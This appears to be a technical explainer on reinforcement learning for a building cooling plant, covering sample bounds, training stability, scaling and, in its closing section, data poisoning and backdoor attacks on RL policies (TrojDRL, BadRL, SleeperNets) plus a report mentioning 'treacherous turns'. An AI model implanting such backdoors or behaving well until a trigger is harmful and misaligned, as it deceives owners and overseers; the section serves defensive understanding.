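Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that any algorithm may need an exponential number of samples when a weighted sum of the features fits the optimal values only approximately. They left open whether an exact fit would help. Weisz and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it does not, at least when the set of actions is exponentially large. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant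 Suboptimality Gap*, proved that learning can still take exponentially many samples even when the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed margin. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion through a general measure of how hard it is to learn while acting.

The difficulty is partly geometric. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If the features of different actions point in such directions, measuring one action gives very little information about the others, and noise can hide even that. The reward may also come only after a long sequence of correct choices. At the plant, the agent makes 12 decisions an hour, so there are 243¹², or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible sequences for each hour. If only one sequence earned a reward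 and the others gave no sign of progress, the agent would have nothing to guide its search. The search is easier in real buildings because even a partly correct sequence usually saves some electricity.

To avoid needing an exponential amount of experience, researchers assume more than that the features fit the optimal values well. They often assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. A Q-learning target computed from any value estimate is then also linear in the features, on average, so the agent's weights can always fit it. Wang and colleagues describe another approach, due to Shariff and Szepesvári, which requires a generative model and a modest set of reference points whose features surround those of every other state and action. The value anywhere else is then a weighted average of values at the reference points, and averaging does not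 magnify errors as extrapolation does. At the plant, the reference points might combine extreme weather and loads with extreme setpoints. The engineer would still have to show from the physics of the chillers that their behavior suits the chosen features.

An engineer can instead restrict the search to a class of policies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, even with a generative model, finding a near-optimal policy in the class takes at least on the order of C/ε² samples, where C reflects how many different state-action pairs the policies can reach at a single step. Twelve fixed daily schedules can reach at most 12 such pairs in a deterministic system. If the error ε is a tenth of the largest possible return, the scale is 12/0.1² = 1,200 samples, or a little over three years at one schedule a day. That is realistic by comparison, but the best of the 12 schedules may not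 be very good.

### Cheaper experience and its risks

**Simulation** reduces the time most. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second produces 10¹⁰ samples in 12 days, and it can start from any state. But more samples do not correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator gives the machine described earlier a 1% chance of tripping at each step and the true chance is 1.1%, the agent will learn a value of 50.3 instead of 47.9, an error more than twice the allowance of 1. A simulator can also look accurate in total energy and still mislead, as the German heating network showed.

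**Demonstrations** from a skilled operator or an existing controller help most when reward depends on a long sequence of actions. With one recorded afternoon of successful pre-cooling, the agent doesn't have to search through billions of alternatives. It can first learn to copy the demonstrator and then improve by trial and error. Copying alone rarely produces a policy better than the demonstrator's, and small errors compound. An agent that departs from the demonstration in 1% of its decisions has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. This may put it in a state that the demonstrator never had to recover from, so a good demonstration set should include recoveries as well as days when nothing went wrong.

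**Logs** supply experience that the owner already has. The plant's three years of records average about 640 transitions for each pairing of the 41 states with the 12 settings that the old controller used, while the third-power scaling suggests a million per pairing. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves that learning from a fixed log can be exponentially harder than learning by interaction, even when the features represent the optimal values exactly. His construction pairs systems that differ in what one action does. In one system, the best policy is to repeat that action, while in the other it is to take a different action and stop. If the log contains nothing close to the crucial action, a learner cannot tell which system produced it, but an agent that can experiment may be able to find out.

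Starting training from logs is safer than relying on them alone. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy on past records, let it continue learning in service, and use the new records to prepare the next deployment. This reduces live exploration but doesn't eliminate it, so the operator has to decide which settings the agent may try.

**State abstraction** shrinks the problem by treating each group of states as a single state. If the engineer keeps four readings with three levels each, the plant has 81 states and 19,683 state-action pairs. The third-power scaling then gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples, or 23 days in the fast simulator. Grouping loses nothing if, for every action, all the states in a group give the same reward and have the same probabilities of moving to each group.

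If grouped states call for different actions, the agent may learn an average that hides the difference. Suppose an abstraction omits the temperature of the chilled-water tank, and a certain setting is worth −380 when the tank is cold and −420 when it is warm. An agent that sees both equally often learns roughly −400. If the tank was cold in 90% of the training data, it learns −384. Neither estimate is right for a cold tank or a warm one, and more data from the same source will not separate the two cases. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* extends its convergence results to such grouped states, so convergence is not evidence that the grouping was sound. A better check is to split a group by an omitted reading and compare what happened next in each part.

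A related shortcut is to decide less often, though this slows the controller's reactions. Suppose the plant decides every hour, with the same horizon of eight hours and the same error as a percentage of the largest value. Under the third-power scaling, it needs a twelfth as many samples but also produces a twelfth as many each year, so the project takes just as long. Plain Q-learning would need about 800,000 years instead of 9.5 million, because its sample requirement depends more steeply on the horizon.

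### Why the bounds do not predict a particular system

A worst-case bound covers every system with a given number of states and actions, including ones designed to be difficult. Most equipment is easier to learn to control. The plant's 20 readings are physically linked, so most of the 10²⁰ combinations never occur, and similar settings have similar effects. The policy also does not need accurate values in states it never visits, whereas the bounds apply to learning accurate values in every state at once.

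In tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, D4PG learned to make a simulated humanoid walk well in some 30 million steps, assuming 1,000 steps an episode. Dividing each of the humanoid's 67 observations into ten levels would give 10⁶⁷ states, far too many for a tabular method to learn from that much experience. The result is evidence that neural networks can generalise across states on that task, but it does not guarantee that they will on others.

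The amount of data needed also depends on how much reward a bad starting state can lose, which the number of states doesn't measure. Owners usually care about average cost without discounting, and Zurek and Chen prove that the data needed for this goal scales as SA·H/ε². Here ε is the error in average reward per step, and H is one plus the largest total advantage that any starting state has over another. With five-minute steps, H is 25 if the worst start loses the equivalent of two hours of full reward. If it loses 20 hours, H is 241 and the agent needs almost ten times as much data. Two buildings with identical sensors could differ by that much because one has a far larger thermal store.

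The bounds are too optimistic in other respects, because they assume that the agent observes the full state and that the system never changes. Over the 14 years in the table, the condenser would foul, tenants would move and the owner would probably replace a chiller, so the early samples would no longer describe the current plant.

A learning curve gives a more useful estimate. The engineer can train in a simulator on 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million transitions, with several random seeds at each size, and see where the return stops improving. The plant would take nine and a half years to generate 1 million transitions, so if the return is still rising at that size, live data alone will not be enough, however well the algorithm performs elsewhere. If the return levels off at 100,000, about a year of varied operation might be enough, with a margin for simulator error.

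## Keeping neural-network training stable at scale

A learning curve is a useful guide only if training is stable. If the return stops rising at 100,000 transitions, the agent may have learned all it can, or its value estimates may have become inaccurate. When a neural network estimates the values, correcting one can also change others that the agent uses to compute its next targets.

### The deadly triad

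Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, identified three ingredients that can together make value estimates grow without limit. They call the combination the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: a neural network or a weighted sum of features replaces the table.
- Bootstrapping: the agent learns an estimate from another estimate, as Q-learning does when its target includes the value of the next state.
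- Off-policy data: the transitions come from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating, such as the old controller at the cooling plant.

Their textbook illustrates the danger with two states and a single weight w, a simplified form of an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the agent updates only the first state:

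target = 0 + 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w

error = 1.98w − w = 0.98w

new w = w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

Each update raises the first state's value towards the target, but it also raises the second state's value, which raises the target. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. With a step size of 0.01, w still grows ten-thousandfold, but this takes about 950 updates. The agent can represent the correct values exactly, but every update moves it further from them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar example and calls the correct answer a repelling equilibrium.

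Updates to the second state can prevent this. If that state leads back to itself, its target is 1.98w and its estimate is 2w, so each update there multiplies w by 0.996. It takes 24 of these updates to cancel one update of the first state. An agent that learns on-policy makes enough of them because it spends most of its time in the second state. An agent that samples the two states equally often makes too few, and w grows by about 9% with each pair of updates. Something similar could happen at the plant if the logs held many mild mornings and few hot afternoons. Training on the mornings would also shift the afternoon estimates, with little data to correct them.

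According to Murphy, this instability arises because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Fitting a model to recorded temperatures does, since the records do not change. This kind of instability therefore comes from learning values, which most model-free methods do. On-policy data makes it less likely, and guarantees convergence when the agent evaluates a fixed policy using a weighted sum of features. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which on-policy training also diverged.

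### How often values diverge in practice

The two-state example is unusually rigid because it has only one weight. When DeepMind researchers added a second adjustable parameter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018), the values rose sharply and then returned to zero.

They found the same pattern in deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings on each game and ran each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The researchers recorded "soft divergence" whenever an estimate passed that limit. Estimates never grew without bound, but they often passed a million before falling back.

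Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 61% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the settings:

| Change in the settings | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| Replay that favours surprising transitions, from none to strong | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |
| Network size, from small to larger | 53% to 67% | About 10% throughout |

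Runs with impossible values usually played worse. But some runs with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, because the estimates, though all too high, ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also achieved the best scores despite being less stable under plain Q-learning. An impossible value is therefore a reason to investigate a policy but does not prove that the policy is bad.

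### What each remedy fixes and costs

A target network is a copy of the value network that the agent uses only to compute targets. The agent refreshes the copy periodically, every 2,500 decisions in the Atari experiments. This stops the target from moving with every update, but new information takes longer to spread. In the two-state example, a target network slows the growth of w but doesn't stop it. If the agent refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w settles near 1.98 times its old value before each refresh. It then takes about 1,400 updates to grow ten-thousandfold, compared with 99 without a target network. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies the theory of target networks, but only for weighted sums of features, so it offers no guarantee for a deep network.

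Double Q-learning addresses the upward bias described earlier, which comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. One network picks the best next action and the other estimates its value, so an action inflates the target only if both networks rate it highly. In the Atari experiments, a variant that corrected this bias without a fixed target reduced soft divergence from 61% to 33%. Combining the correction with a fixed target worked better. Double Q-learning adds little computation because the agent already has both networks.

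Experience replay stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Successive readings at the plant are nearly identical, so training on them in order would fit the network to recent conditions and make it worse on earlier ones. Replay mixes old and new readings, and it lets the agent use each expensive transition many times. However, old transitions come from old policies, which makes the data more off-policy. Sampling transitions with large errors more often makes this worse, as the table shows.

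Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a common average and spread. In the two-state example, the weights grew without limit because the second state's feature was twice as large as the first's. If all feature vectors have the same length, the next state's value cannot rise faster than the value being updated, so repeating that single update no longer makes the weights grow without limit. This argument assumes fixed features, but a deep network's features change during training, and some mixes of transitions could still make training unstable. Normalisation also discards the signals' overall magnitude, which may carry useful information. Many current systems use it, including the agents in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), but that study did not compare them with agents trained without it.

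Clipped updates protect the policy instead of the values. PPO compares each action's new probability with its probability when the agent collected the data:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A, where A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than expected, and c is the clip range. Suppose the old policy picked a setting 10% of the time and the setting turned out well. With c = 0.2, the agent gains nothing by raising the probability above 12%. If the setting turned out badly, it gains nothing by going below 8%. This limits how far a lucky result can change the policy, but it also slows learning from real improvements. The clip range also needs careful tuning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that the upper limit affected both the learning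 speed and the final performance of a widely used method. A method called CISPO, which caps each sample's weight but still learns from it, performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

Conservative methods for learning from logs lower the value estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the log. The plant's logs cover only 12 of the 243 settings. If all settings are worth −400 and the estimates for the other 231 have independent random errors of about 10, the highest of those estimates will be about −372. A live agent would try that setting and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed log cannot. If the conservative penalty is too weak, the agent still picks overestimated settings, and if it is too strong, the agent stays with the old controller's 12 settings and improves little. The engineer often cannot tell from the log alone which has happened, and so needs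 a simulator or a cautious live trial to set the penalty.

### Whether more data and compute help predictably

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that small experiments can predict the results of larger ones for off-policy value-based methods, at least with fairly small models and continued data collection. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more updates per transition. Extra updates are attractive at the plant, where computing is cheap and transitions are scarce, but they also repeat the bootstrapping step that can amplify errors.

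Zheng and colleagues fitted trends to small runs of an actor-critic method in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, then tested the predictions by training with 10 and 100 times as much compute. Average return was hard to extrapolate, so they used Elo, the rating system from chess. Two agents attempt the same test levels, and the one with the higher return wins each level. Elo predictions of win rate were off by about 6 percentage points at 10 times the compute and were about 11 points too optimistic at 100 times. The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the benchmark's maximum score, against a previous best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames compared with the earlier agent's 4 billion. The plant would need about 1.3 million years to produce 135 billion transitions.

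Elo is also a poor measure for an operator, because a policy could beat the old one on 80% of test days by saving a few dollars and overheat the building on the other 20%. Elo scaled predictably, but it is not enough to determine whether the plant can use the policy.

In Craftax, the agent learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting. For a time, smaller networks did better than larger ones, because the agent was replacing one skill with another and needed little extra capacity. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment. A plant's policy could likewise improve its yearly return while losing the ability to handle heatwaves, so engineers should track performance separately for each type of weather.

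#### Long horizons

Scaling fails most clearly when an agent learns long tasks from logs. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. The plant would take about 9,500 years to produce that much data. They removed other difficulties by giving the agent exact state readings and data that covered the task well. All four standard methods they tested still failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the standard size, did better on some tasks but didn't master them.

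They isolated the cause with a simpler task, a combination lock in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions in hundreds or thousands of consecutive states. They compared targets that bootstrap after one step with targets that first use 64 steps of real rewards. With 4,096 states, information from the goal must pass through 4,096 estimates in the first case and only 64 in the second. The one-step agent performed worse as the lock got longer, and its values were much further from the truth, although both agents had similar temporal-difference errors. That error measures only whether neighbouring estimates agree, so an operator cannot take a low training loss as evidence that the values are right.

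Shortening the horizon helped more than enlarging the network. Using several steps of real reward improved results on many tasks, and splitting the policy into a high-level part that picks an intermediate goal and a low-level part that reaches it helped on others. SHARSA, which does both, was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. These methods assume that the logged behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, which may not be true of an old building controller.

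Segments can also be too short. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If the plant's engineer judges decisions only by three-hour segments, chilling the tank overnight for the next afternoon looks like an expense with no benefit. A better approach is to make the segments long enough to include the relevant delays, or to keep an estimate of the value of the cooling stored in the tank at the end of each segment.

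These studies provide little evidence about network depth, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the depth and varied only the width. But a much larger network still failed on Park and colleagues' tasks, so adding parameters does not always overcome the difficulty of a long horizon.

### Language models as a counterexample

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the claim that model-free learning fails in vast state spaces. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, against 10²⁰ states in the plant's full table. Reinforcement learning with model-free policy gradients still reliably improves these models at mathematics and programming.

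In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, often 16, and a program checks them. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score −1, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average score is −0.5. Each correct answer then has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 1.5, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. GRPO rescales the advantages by their spread and makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

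A model with random weights would almost never earn a reward, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, with each move written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. Random tokens would produce a particular move about once in 43 million (81⁴) attempts. The model earns a reward only if every move is right, so a puzzle that needs three correct moves would take about 8 × 10²² attempts. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of existing text or games, makes success common enough to learn from. A pretrained model that solves a puzzle 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

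Shen and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning. A model's prediction error after pretraining was a good guide to its performance after reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, so at small budgets nearly all the compute was best spent on the earlier stages.

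The gains can also be large and predictable. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) comparing training methods. They described performance as an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max the ceiling, C the compute, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run followed the curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. With the fitted values C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raises the share of the possible gain achieved from about 93% to 98%. Three repeated runs of a smaller version gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

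The forecast depends heavily on which curve is fitted. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a pass rate of 1.0, or perfect performance. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the curve predicts performance on similar questions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training mixture and the subject.

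Cheng and colleagues also found that, after training on mathematics, a model with 14 billion parameters used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question in 16 attempts, down from 3.24. It usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that it had mainly learned to prefer strategies it already had. On one planning task, however, its success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though more attempts might have revealed it. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues similarly found correct moves that had been nearly absent before reinforcement learning.

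Language models are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a huge number of states alone makes model-free learning fail. They are weaker evidence that it would work at the plant. Appending a token to a text has no uncertain physical effect, so there are no environment dynamics to model. Training can also repeat the same question 16 times, but conditions at the plant never repeat exactly. GRPO also has no critic and does not bootstrap, so it avoids one part of the deadly triad. A plant operator could try to copy the most important ingredient, pretraining, by first training a policy on simulators or logs from many buildings. But written text is far more plentiful than building records with varied setpoints.

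### Signs that training is failing

Impossible values are the easiest sign of instability to check for. If an interval at the plant never costs more than $20, including penalties, then at γ = 0.99 every true value lies between −2,000 and 0. An estimate of 150 would imply that running the plant earns money. The engineer should set an alarm at these limits and log the largest and smallest estimates throughout training, because values can explode and recover before the run ends.

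Training can also collapse late. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a GRPO recipe after about 6,000, so shorter trials would have missed both failures. The share of answers that ran past the length limit was a useful warning sign. When it reached 10% to 15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In the more stable recipe, it stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. Another method, GSPO, sometimes diverged partway through. Restarting from a saved copy fixed this for the model with 8 billion parameters but not for a larger one. Engineers should therefore save copies regularly and test a method for as long as they intend to run it in production.

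A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is a unit that outputs zero for every input. Its gradient is also zero, so training no longer changes it. The policy may perform well until the owner replaces a chiller, and then adapt more slowly than a new network would. A direct test is to train the old network and a fresh one on the same new data and compare their progress.

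This matters most for policies that keep learning in service, which Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) recommend in *Position* wherever a reward signal remains available. They point to Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and retrains on fresh data about every two hours. Its developers reported a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. The plant's policy makes 288 decisions a day, so it would learn far more slowly from live data, and each mistake would do more harm than an unwanted suggestion. Periodic retraining from a fresh network is probably safer there, because the new network doesn't inherit any loss of plasticity and the operator has a fixed policy to test.

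### How many seeds to run

The same code and data can produce a good policy with one random seed and a poor one with another. Published studies differ in how many runs they use to account for this. Khatri and colleagues used three runs to estimate their margin of error, Park and colleagues generally used four seeds, and Zheng and colleagues used five to compare settings and ten for their main results. A reasonable rule is to run at least five seeds when choosing between settings and at least ten before claiming that a training method is reliable.

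A small number of training runs can easily miss failures. If a method fails on 20% of seeds, three runs have only a 49% chance of including a failure, while ten have an 89% chance. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 successes in a row. That many runs may be practical in a simulator but not on a live plant.

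Engineers should choose the number of seeds in advance and report every result, including crashed runs. Zheng and colleagues summarise their runs by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, because one extreme run cannot distort it. But this can also hide the result that matters most to an operator. Suppose six of eight seeds cut the electricity bill by 9%, 10%, 10%, 11%, 11% and 12%, and the other two raise it by 25% and 30%. The interquartile mean is a 10% saving, but the ordinary mean is a 1% saving. A report should therefore give the interquartile mean with a confidence interval, the worst seed, and the number of seeds that broke a limit.

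The plant will run only one of these policies. If the engineer picks the best of ten seeds by its score on a set of test days, some of its lead will be due to luck, so the engineer needs to test the chosen policy again on different days.

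## How poisoned training data changes a policy

An attacker who poisons the training data may alter the states, actions, rewards or feedback from which a policy learns. Stable training does not prevent the harm, because ten training runs with different random seeds can all settle on the same bad policy if they use the same forged log.

### What an attacker could alter

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) classifies attacks by what the attacker alters, because each kind needs different access. In its example of a system that recommends items to users, an attacker could raise a teenager's recorded age (a state), add an item to the recommendations (an action) or fake a click (a reward). The owner of the cooling plant also has to consider attacks on human feedback, the simulator and any downloaded policy.

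| Target | Who could reach it | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Anyone on the building network or beside the sensor | A heater near the outdoor thermometer makes mild days look hot |
| Logged actions | Staff or contractors who maintain the database | The log credits one setting with another's results |
| Rewards | Whoever supplies the meter or writes the cost script | A setting looks a dollar cheaper than it is |
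| Human feedback | Tenants, if their comfort votes count towards the reward | One company votes "too warm" every hour |
| Simulator | The firm that wrote it | Simulated chillers tolerate water that would damage real ones |
| Downloaded policy | Whoever trained it or hosts the file | A policy from another building contains hidden behaviour |

Some of these attacks need no break-in. A tenant who likes a cold office can poison the reward simply by voting.

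### How many records an attacker needs

Suppose a system has one state and two actions, with average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The agent learns from a fixed log by averaging the rewards for each action, and an attacker can change the reward in any record by at most 1. If the attacker adds 1 to a fraction f of the worse action's records, its average becomes 0.9 + f. Altering just over 10% of those records therefore makes the worse action look better. In general, the attacker needs

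f > gap / maximum change

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. Close decisions are the cheapest to reverse, but reversing them also costs the owner the least reward. This is little comfort if the reward leaves something out. Two settings at the plant may differ by a few cents in electricity and a great deal in chiller wear.

The fraction applies only to the attacked action's records, so rarely used actions are the most exposed. Suppose one of the old controller's 12 settings appears 1,000 times in the plant's three-year log and costs an average of $4.40 per interval, compared with $4.00 for the best setting. If the attacker can lower each recorded cost by $4, falsifying 101 records, or 0.03% of the log, is enough to bring this setting's average below the best setting's.

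### Why sequential learning changes the problem

An agent that learns online collects new data using the policy it learned from earlier data, so an altered record can change its later behaviour and therefore the data it collects next. An image classifier usually has its whole training set before training starts, and a false label on one photograph does not change the others.

This complicates the attacker's work. Sun and Huang's team point out that the future data does not exist yet, and that a seemingly bad action may have good results later. At the plant, an attacker trying to waste money by steering the agent towards the most expensive setting at 2 a.m. might instead teach it to chill the tank for the afternoon, which would save money.

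The same feedback loop can make a small attack last. Suppose the same two actions give rewards of exactly 1.0 and 0.9 and have no later consequences, and the agent starts with correct estimates and a step size of 0.1. Two false records that show a reward of 0 for the better action lower its estimate from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. The agent now prefers the worse action, and each accurate record of that action leaves its estimate at 0.9.

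The agent can undo the damage only by exploring. If it chooses at random in 10% of its decisions, it tries the better action about 5% of the time. It needs seven unpoisoned trials of that action to raise the estimate above 0.9 again, which takes about 140 decisions. An agent on a live system usually corrects an inflated estimate sooner, but one that learns from a fixed log can't correct either error.

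### Degrading and steering a policy

Some attackers only want to lower the policy's return, while others want to steer the agent towards a particular target policy. Sun and colleagues argue that lowering the return is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the system, because the attacker must first discover which behaviour is worst and then lead the agent to it. Their method imitates the learner to predict the effect of each alteration, and uses its limited number of attacks when the policy is easiest to change. They report that it achieved both goals against policy gradient agents without prior knowledge of the environment.

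In 2019 Ma and colleagues framed steering as an optimisation problem: find the smallest change to the data that makes the target policy optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 to attackers who alter transitions as well as rewards. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, use a version that can be written as follows, with π† for the target policy and a tilde for each altered quantity:

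minimise ½ Σ (r̃(s, a) − r(s, a))² + ½ρ Σ δ(s, a)²

subject to Q̃(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̃(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a

and Q̃(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) Q̃(s′, π†(s′))

The first line measures the total change, where δ(s, a) is the probability that the attacker replaces the recorded next state with a random reachable one, and ρ weights these replacements relative to changes to rewards. The second line requires the target action to beat every alternative by a margin m. The third line keeps the altered values consistent with one another, since changing one reward affects the values of earlier states.

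In the one-state example, both actions lead back to the same state, so their future values cancel. The smallest attack lowers the better action's average reward and raises the worse one's, each by 0.05 plus half the margin. Because the size of an attack is measured by squared changes, this attack is half the size of one that moves a single reward by 0.1 plus the margin.

Poisoning also affects model-based learning. Ma and colleagues attacked agents that learn a model from a batch of data, and a planner given false rewards also optimizes for the wrong goal. Both early formulations assume that the attacker knows the environment's transition probabilities. Li, Zhang and Wu instead estimate these probabilities from the agent's own experience, though they test the method only in a maze.

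*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows that an attacker can also steer an agent toward a target policy by intercepting its actions. When the agent picks an action outside the target policy, the attacker sometimes substitutes a much worse one, and the agent attributes the bad result to the action it picked. The attacker leaves the target policy's actions unchanged, so the agent comes to rate them as the best.

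A fast learner is easier to steer in this way, because it abandons the other actions sooner. Against one efficient form of Q-learning, the number of interventions grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions, so going from 10,000 decisions to 1 million would increase the interventions by about half. The proof covers only finite tables of states and actions, and the target policy can't be the worst possible one.

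### Backdoors from TrojDRL to SleeperNets

A backdoor is behaviour implanted in a policy and activated only by a particular input, called the trigger. At the plant, an unusual value from one sensor might trigger a switch to the warmest water setpoint. The owner's acceptance tests would show normal returns unless they included the trigger.

The one-state example helps to explain why backdoors need so little poisoned data. An attacker who wants to reverse the ranking of two actions in an ordinary state has to outweigh the honest records of that state. But honest data contains few or no states with the trigger, so the attacker supplies nearly all the records of those states. The network still needs enough examples to learn the trigger, but they can be a tiny share of the dataset.

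Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, reported what they believed was the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning. They stamped a 3-by-3 patch of pixels onto some frames of Atari games. In those frames, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. The negative rewards are essential because, if every action earned +1, the critic would learn that triggered states are good whichever action the agent takes, and no action would have an advantage over the rest.

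Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the policies played almost as well as clean ones when the patch was absent. Such percentages are small partly because the training runs are so long. 20,000 records would be 19% of what the plant records in a year.

BadRL, published by Cui and colleagues in 2024, uses a separate Q-network to find the states where the target action does the most harm, and poisons those states. The attacker needs access to the owner's environment to train that network.

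Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that fixed rewards such as +1 and −1 cannot always implant a backdoor. If the target action at the plant adds $30 to later costs, a difference of 2 in the immediate reward is too small to make the agent prefer it. After an episode ends, the SleeperNets attack estimates the later return from the record and subtracts it from the altered reward. In a triggered state, the agent's return then depends only on whether it chose the target action. The attack also adjusts the preceding reward so that the values of ordinary states stay the same.

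Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on six simulated tasks, including driving, trading and two Atari games. They restricted TrojDRL and BadRL to the access that SleeperNets needs, so TrojDRL could not change actions and BadRL used a handmade trigger. Attack success is the probability that the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present.

| Attack | Attack success, range over six tasks | Normal return, as a share of a clean agent's |
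|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, restricted | 57.2% to 99.8% | 26.6% to 100% |
| BadRL, restricted | 0.2% to 99.3% | 83.6% to 100% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 96.5% to 100% |

These results are averages over three seeds, and each attack's result comes from the better of two reward settings. Rathbun and colleagues report altering less than 0.05% of the data, partly because their attack pauses whenever its success rate reaches 100%. With a fixed budget on a motorway-merging task, SleeperNets had to alter 0.25% of the data to achieve a success rate above 95%.

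Cancelling the later return can also make the poisoned rewards easy to spot. If the next state at the plant has a value of −390, the attacker has to add about 386 to a reward that should lie between −20 and 0. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who scans for outliers might notice this, although their attack can also work with the cancellation reduced or turned off.

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that backdoors are less dependable than the SleeperNets results imply. Some triggers with fixed positions and values failed completely, while the paper's optimised triggers succeeded 97% to 99.9% of the time on four tasks with PPO. Poisoning a simulated hopping robot from the start of training kept its normal performance near zero, which any owner would notice. The attack therefore waits until the normal policy has stabilised, so the attacker has to be able to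 follow the policy's progress.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also describes uneven results. The programme's evaluation team had early success with backdoored agents but mixed results with groups of interacting agents and with "treacherous turns", in which an agent behaves well until a chosen condition arises.

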